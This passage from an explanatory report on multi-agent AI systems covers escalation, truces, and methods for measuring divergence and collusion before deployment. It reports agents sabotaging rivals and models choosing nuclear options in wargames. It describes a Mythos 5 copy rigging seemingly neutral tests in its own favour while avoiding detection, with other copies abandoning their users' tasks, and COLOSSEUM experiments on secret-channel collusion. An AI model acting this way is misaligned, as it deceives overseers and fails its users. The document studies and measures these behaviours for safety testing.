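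The number of decisions, not just escalation, explains part of the difference between 2% and 95%. Payne's games averaged about 31 choices, counting both sides. If each choice had carried a 1.9% chance of nuclear use, the highest rate that Jensen and colleagues found for any model, about 45% of games would have included nuclear use even if neither side reacted to the other. The two studies also used different models and options, and answers in the benchmark earned no territory.

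The benchmark shows that a first provocation could arise by chance. All five answers to an identical prompt agreed only 43% of the time, and on 24% of prompts one model's five answers included both nuclear and non-nuclear options. This variation is just noise in a single question, but in a game a chance threat enters the opponent's context, and the opponent may respond to it.

The state the model was advising mattered more than shared wording. Sentences that described a threat to the state's survival and raised the possibility of a strategic nuclear strike increased the share of nuclear options by 8 percentage points for DeepSeek-V3.2 and about 4 for GPT-5.2 and GLM-4.7, but had no significant effect on the other five models. Averaged over all models, the share was 31% for North Korea and 10% for the United States. Some of this difference may reflect real policies, which the models often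 referred to, so it isn't necessarily a bias.

### What stopped the escalation

Somebody apparently noticed the prices on Amazon, and on 19 April profnath's dropped to $106.23. Bordeebook followed at $134.97, again 1.270589 times as much, so its rule had clearly not changed. If profnath's rule had also stayed the same, prices would have climbed back to $23.7 million after about 51 more cycles. Richardson similarly argued that if both sides disarm but keep their grievances, the arms race starts again. A lasting remedy has to change how strongly the agents respond or limit how far they can escalate, for example with a maximum price or a cap on requests.

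One agent can also end the loop by refusing to respond, as some of Anthropic's copies did when they gave up, but then the other side gets its way. GPT-5.2's restraint against other models in Payne's open-ended games had the same drawback, because its opponents learned that they could escalate safely. Restraint worked better between two copies of GPT-5.2, since neither took much advantage of the other.

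Most of the truces in Anthropic's experiment needed communication. The agents first had to realise that their rivals had conflicting instructions and were not simply hostile. They then explained themselves in shared files or in notes attached to their code, often with an apology. They also removed their sabotage and asked for a human to decide. For the overloaded queue, Anthropic suggests a central forum where agents can agree on common rules, though it expects the result to depend on the model and its instructions. Communication can fail, as it did in Anthropic's repeated prisoner's dilemma.

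Appeals to norms may also reduce escalation. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) simulated a crisis between allies over Greenland and measured how often agents chose military posturing, economic pressure, hostile rhetoric or withdrawal from the alliance. Framing the dispute in terms of norms made agents choose these moves much less often.

Agents sometimes reach a truce that their users would not have wanted. In several episodes, copies of Mythos 5 agreed to time the program in each language and keep the fastest version. The copy working in Rust, a language known for speed, looked for tests that would seem neutral but favour its own version, and reminded itself not to get caught. The other two accepted the result and abandoned the jobs their users had given them.

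## How to measure and predict divergence before deployment

Before releasing several copies of an agent, a developer will want to know whether a small difference in reward or context could make them diverge, collude or escalate. This is harder to test than one agent's behaviour, because a group can end up in a different state by chance. A researcher has to show that adding the difference changes the outcome by more than the outcome varies between runs without it.

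### Why one run of each condition is not enough

In the opening example, two agents book slots at a loading dock. If they collide in 40% of runs whether their instructions read "book a slot" or "book a slot promptly", the wording has no effect. But a researcher who runs each wording once will still see a collision with one wording but not the other 48% of the time (2 × 0.4 × 0.6).

Now suppose that "promptly" really raises the collision rate from 40% to 60%. With one run of each wording, the new one looks worse 36% of the time, the same 48% of the time, and better 16% of the time. With 20 runs of each, the measured difference is typically off by about 15 percentage points, and the true difference is only 20. The researcher needs about 100 runs of each wording for an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the 5% significance level.

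A hundred agents in one run can't replace a hundred separate runs, because the agents influence one another. If one early choice leads the whole group to the same answer, their hundred answers count as only one observation.

Setting the temperature to zero doesn't eliminate variation between runs. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) compared repeated runs of Qwen3-32B on programming tasks. Two runs typically differed by the 9th token at the default temperature and by the 32nd at temperature zero. In one pair at temperature zero, the first 93 tokens were identical, but the runs then took different approaches to the task. *Numerical Instability and Chaos* (2026) distinguishes inputs for which rounding dominates the output from inputs for which a change in the input has a larger effect than rounding. Repeating runs without changing the reward or context shows how much variation to expect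 from repetition alone.

### Changing one thing at a time

The cleanest comparison starts two runs from the same saved state and changes one thing in one of them, as Fish and colleagues did when they implanted sentences about price wars. *Low-Margin Branch Points in Deterministic LLM Deliberation* (Shimao and Khern-am-nuai, 2026) applied this method to a committee of five copies of a small Qwen model, which discussed health policy for 20 rounds and then chose one of three options. The researchers first replayed 16 runs from a saved state without changing anything, and all 16 matched the original exactly, so any later difference had to come from their intervention. They changed the model's internal activity while it produced one token, by between 0.1% and 100% of that activity's size.

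The effect depended on the margin, the gap between the model's scores for its two most likely tokens. The intervention changed the text within the next ten tokens in 11.8% of 5,120 trials where the margin was small, and in none of 2,560 trials where it was large. More than half of the changed texts came from the largest interventions, and without those trials the rate at small margins was 6%. A tester can therefore use small margins to find where a run is most likely to branch.

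Shimao and Khern-am-nuai continued 15 of the altered runs to the end. The text stayed different in all 15, but the committee's preferences or decision changed in only four, and three ended with a different final decision. All 15 runs had already branched, so these figures don't show how often a small disturbance would change a decision in ordinary use.

When the difference is between agents, the researcher also has to repeat the test with the difference swapped. Suppose agent 1 gets the early slot in 90% of runs when it has the extra note about ice cream, and in 60% when agent 2 has the note instead. Across both setups, the agent with the note gets the slot 65% of the time and agent 1 gets it 75% of the time, so being agent 1 matters more than having the note. Without the swap, the researcher would have credited the note with the whole effect.

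### How fast runs move apart

Shimao, Khern-am-nuai and Kim (2026), in *Collective AI can amplify tiny perturbations into divergent decisions*, measured divergence between whole runs of similar committees. In each round, every agent stated how strongly it preferred each of the three options, and the average of these preferences was the committee's position. For R runs, the divergence in round t is the average distance between the positions of every pair of runs:

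D(t) = [2 / (R(R − 1))] × Σ distance between runs i and j in round t

The researchers then fitted a straight line to the logarithm of D(t) from round 3 to round 20. Its slope, λ, is positive if the runs tend to move apart.

The committee received 20 versions of each of 12 scenarios, on a computer set up so that exact reruns gave identical results. The versions had the same facts and options and differed only in phrasing or formatting. The runs still diverged in nearly every scenario, and the committee often reached a different decision. When the agents judged without discussion, their decisions were often less sensitive to wording. Testing the agents separately could therefore make the committee look more stable than it is.

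Shimao and colleagues also repeated runs at temperature zero with unchanged prompts, using AI companies' online services. The table shows the results for one scenario. The last column is calculated from the slope.

| Committee | λ | Growth in distance from round 3 to round 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Copies of one model, no roles | 0.022 | 1.5 times |
| Copies of one model, assigned roles | 0.054 | 2.5 times |
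| Different models, no roles | 0.095 | 5 times |
| Different models, assigned roles | 0.052 | 2.4 times |

Giving agents roles increased divergence among copies of the same model but reduced it among different models, so a developer can't test each feature separately and add up the effects. Cutting agents' memory from 15 past arguments to 3 lowered λ in all four scenarios where the researchers tried it.

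A high λ doesn't necessarily mean decisions will change, since a very small distance can grow fivefold and still be small. A tester should also record how often the final decision differs.

### Distance between policies

D(t) compares runs, whereas System Neural Diversity (SND) compares agents within one run. Bettini, Shankar and Prorok (2023), in *System Neural Diversity*, introduced it for teams of learning agents. It is the average distance between the policies of every pair of agents:

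SND = [2 / (n(n − 1))] × Σ d(i, j)

To find d(i, j), the researcher gives agents i and j the same observations and compares their probabilities of choosing each action. Using the same observations ensures that the comparison measures differences in policy rather than circumstances. The comparison uses the Wasserstein distance, which is the least work needed to turn one probability distribution into the other, based on how much probability must move and how far. If two robots' speeds follow bell curves of the same width, the distance is the difference between their average speeds.

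If four agents split into two equal groups, with identical policies within each group and a distance of 1 between the groups, then four of the six possible pairs of agents have a distance of 1 and SND is 0.67. With eight agents, SND falls to 0.57 because a larger share of the pairs have identical policies.

Because SND is an average, it can hide a lone deviant or a split into camps. If one agent among 100 is at a distance of 1 from the others, which are all identical, SND is only 0.02. Four agents that are all 0.67 apart have the same SND as the two pairs above, although they form no camps. It is therefore better to look at the full table of distances, which Bettini and colleagues used to confirm that one of their football players had become a goalkeeper. Testing whether camps follow a label also requires a measure of how well label and opinion match, like the one Caticha and colleagues used.

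SND can detect differences between agents that don't show up in their reward. In one of Bettini and colleagues' tasks, two robots carried an unevenly loaded beam through a gap. Robots with a shared policy and robots with separate policies earned the same reward, but the separate policies had clearly diverged, and the robots using them coped better when the researchers added noise to their observations.

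Copies of a language-model agent with identical weights and context have the same policy, so the distance between their policies is zero. To measure how far their experiences have moved those policies apart, a researcher would have to leave each copy's memory in place and give all of them the same new message.

### Learning agents as one noisy system

Agents that are still learning may have policies that never settle. Rudd-Jones, Pérez-Ortiz and Musolesi (2026), in *An Agent-Centric Dynamical Systems Perspective on Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, treat such agents as parts of a single system. If θ₁ and θ₂ are the agents' parameters (the numbers that learning adjusts), each update has the form

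new θ₁ = g₁(θ₁, shared experience) + noise

new θ₂ = g₂(θ₂, shared experience) + noise

The functions g₁ and g₂ stand for the agents' learning rules. The equations are coupled because each agent learns from experience that both agents' actions shape. The noise includes exploration, chance events in the environment and randomness in the updates. Kianercy and Galstyan's equations average this noise away, while Rudd-Jones and colleagues keep it and analyse records of actual training.

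One of their measures is the stationary distribution, which shows where the parameters spend their time in the long run. Another is the Lyapunov exponent, the average rate at which two nearly identical states separate:

λ = (1/h) × ln(gap after h updates / gap at the start), for large h

They also estimate the fractal dimension of the parameters' path, which is about 0 if learning settles at a point and about 1 if it loops. A fractional value above 1 can be a sign of chaos. Recurrence plots mark when the system returns close to an earlier state.

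The researchers trained pairs of neural-network Q-learners, with eight runs per game. In matching pennies, λ was 0.039, so a tiny gap doubles about every 18 updates, and the dimension was 1.15. They interpret this as cycling rather than chaos. The simpler softmax equations predict that the swings in this game die out, so the result is a reason to test the actual learning algorithm.

In the prisoner's dilemma, the stag hunt and Chicken (an anti-coordination game), λ was about zero. But in the stag hunt and Chicken, a slight head start can still decide which outcome the agents reach, even though small disturbances stop growing once the agents have settled. The exponent describes long-run behaviour and can miss this early growth. To detect it, a tester has to start many runs from slightly different points and count how many reach each outcome.

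These measures describe past training, and Rudd-Jones and colleagues do not guarantee that they predict how a new design will behave. Small tests can sometimes predict behavior in larger groups. Tan and colleagues, for example, used pairs of agents to predict how groups of up to 16 would behave.

### Telling teamwork from scatter

SND can't distinguish agents that complement one another from agents that merely differ. *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) introduces a test for this distinction, using a guessing game. Ten copies of GPT-4.1 each chose a whole number from 0 to 50, and the numbers had to add up to a hidden target. The agents could not see one another's guesses and learned only whether the total was too high or too low. If all ten make the same guess as one another every time, the total is a multiple of ten, so they can't reach a target of 143.

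The test uses mutual information, I(X; Y), the number of bits by which knowing X reduces uncertainty about Y. If V is the group's error and X_k is agent k's guess relative to an equal share of the target, the score is

S = I(V now; V next round) − Σ I(X_k now; V next round)

A positive score means that the group's current error predicts its next error better than the individual guesses do when their separate contributions are added up. This suggests synergy, which is information that the parts carry only jointly. For example, if two people toss coins, neither coin alone gives any information about whether the coins match, but together they determine it. Information that several parts each carry is redundant. Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, point out that perfectly synchronised copies can provide only redundant information.

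To rule out chance, Riedl compared each score with scores from scrambled data. Swapping guesses among agents within a round destroys any stable roles, and shifting guesses in time disrupts how agents adjust to one another.

Riedl ran 200 groups under each of three conditions. The plain prompt explained only the game, the persona prompt also gave each agent an invented biography, and the theory-of-mind prompt kept the biography and added an instruction to consider what the others might guess. Success rates did not differ significantly. All three conditions showed signs of synergy in the main tests, but agents' individual habits, such as guessing high, were more stable with personas and most stable with the theory-of-mind prompt. The guesses of three agents together reliably helped predict the group's next error only with the theory-of-mind prompt. Riedl concludes that this prompt turned small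 differences between personas into lasting roles. Every agent with the prompt also had a persona, so we can't tell from this experiment whether the instruction would work without one.

Groups with both synergy and redundancy did better, but neither alone predicted success. This fits the idea that a team needs different roles and a common aim.

The test isn't yet reliable enough to certify a particular team. Only about 3.5% of individual groups had a significant score at the 5% level, so the evidence comes from combining hundreds of groups. The results also depended on the analysis. One check used a related measure, with guesses sorted into three categories instead of two. Synergy appeared only in the plain and persona conditions after one correction for time trends, and only in the theory-of-mind condition after a stricter one.

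### Colosseum: what agents plan and what they do

Agents can also coordinate well for the wrong purpose. *COLOSSEUM* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) presents a framework for detecting collusion within teams that are supposed to share a goal. In one of its tasks, agents discuss who should take which software job and then each chooses one.

The framework measures actions by regret, the extra reward an agent could have earned by choosing differently while the others' choices stayed the same. Coalition advantage is the average regret of outsiders minus that of coalition members. If each outsider has a regret of 3 points and each member has a regret of 1, the advantage is 2.

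A weight λ, unrelated to the growth rates above, describes how far an agent pursues the coalition's goal instead of the team's:

agent's objective = (1 − λ) × team's goal + λ × coalition's goal

The specified λ is the weight that the prompt implies, and the empirical λ is the weight that the agents' behaviour suggests. Collusion is unprompted if the specified λ is zero but the empirical λ is positive. In the reverse case, which the paper calls "collusion on paper", agents plan to collude but don't choose actions that help the coalition.

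Nakamura and colleagues tested 19 models by giving two randomly chosen agents a secret channel without suggesting that they collude. In another condition, they also told the pair to maximise its joint reward. They compared both conditions with a team that had no secret channel, and an AI judge rated the conversations for collusion from 0 to 5.

| Change from the team without a secret channel | Channel only | Channel and instruction |
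|---|---|---|
| Models with a higher coalition advantage | 11 of 19 | 15 of 19 |
| Models whose judge score rose by at least 1 | 2 of 19 | 15 of 19 |

An increase in 11 of 19 models is weak evidence of unprompted collusion, because even a tiny increase counts. If the channel had no effect and each model were equally likely to go up or down, there would be a 32% chance that 11 or more would go up.

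A stronger test compares runs with the same random seed, which gives both teams the same task. With the channel alone, the average judge score rose by 0.51 (95% confidence interval 0.35 to 0.71). Coalition advantage rose by 0.31, but its interval ran from −0.52 to 1.19, so the true effect could be zero. The test therefore shows that the channel changed what the agents wrote, but doesn't establish that it changed what they did. When the researchers increased the number of seeds from 10 to 50 for GPT-4.1-mini, advantage rose significantly. But they had picked that model because its effect already looked large, and they treat the result as exploratory.

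Some of the increase in the judge's scores may reflect ordinary coordination. The channel gave two agents both secrecy and more opportunity to communicate, and the experiment can't separate the effects of each. In the paper's example of unprompted collusion, an agent mostly suggests that the pair avoid duplicating work.

### What tests before deployment can miss

Some biases appear only in groups, as in Flint and colleagues' experiments, so a developer should test the planned number of agents together, with the memory and communication they will have when deployed.

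Simplified tasks leave out slower processes. In Colosseum, each agent makes one final decision, and the auditor knows in advance which agents might form a coalition. On OpenAI's message board, by contrast, cooperation grew over several days, and investigators had to work out afterwards who had taken part.

Test results also go out of date when a provider replaces a model. Saving a set of starting states and rerunning the tests from them after every change to the model, prompt or memory is more useful than relying on a threshold measured once.

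The largest gap in testing is mixed populations of agents. Most of Colosseum's experiments used teams running on one model, while agents in a real market may belong to competing firms that keep their prompts secret. Nobody can rerun such a market with one change, and there is little field data to show whether laboratory results hold there. A firm can at least save its own agents' contexts, model versions and settings, so that after an incident it could replay its side of the interaction and test which difference mattered.
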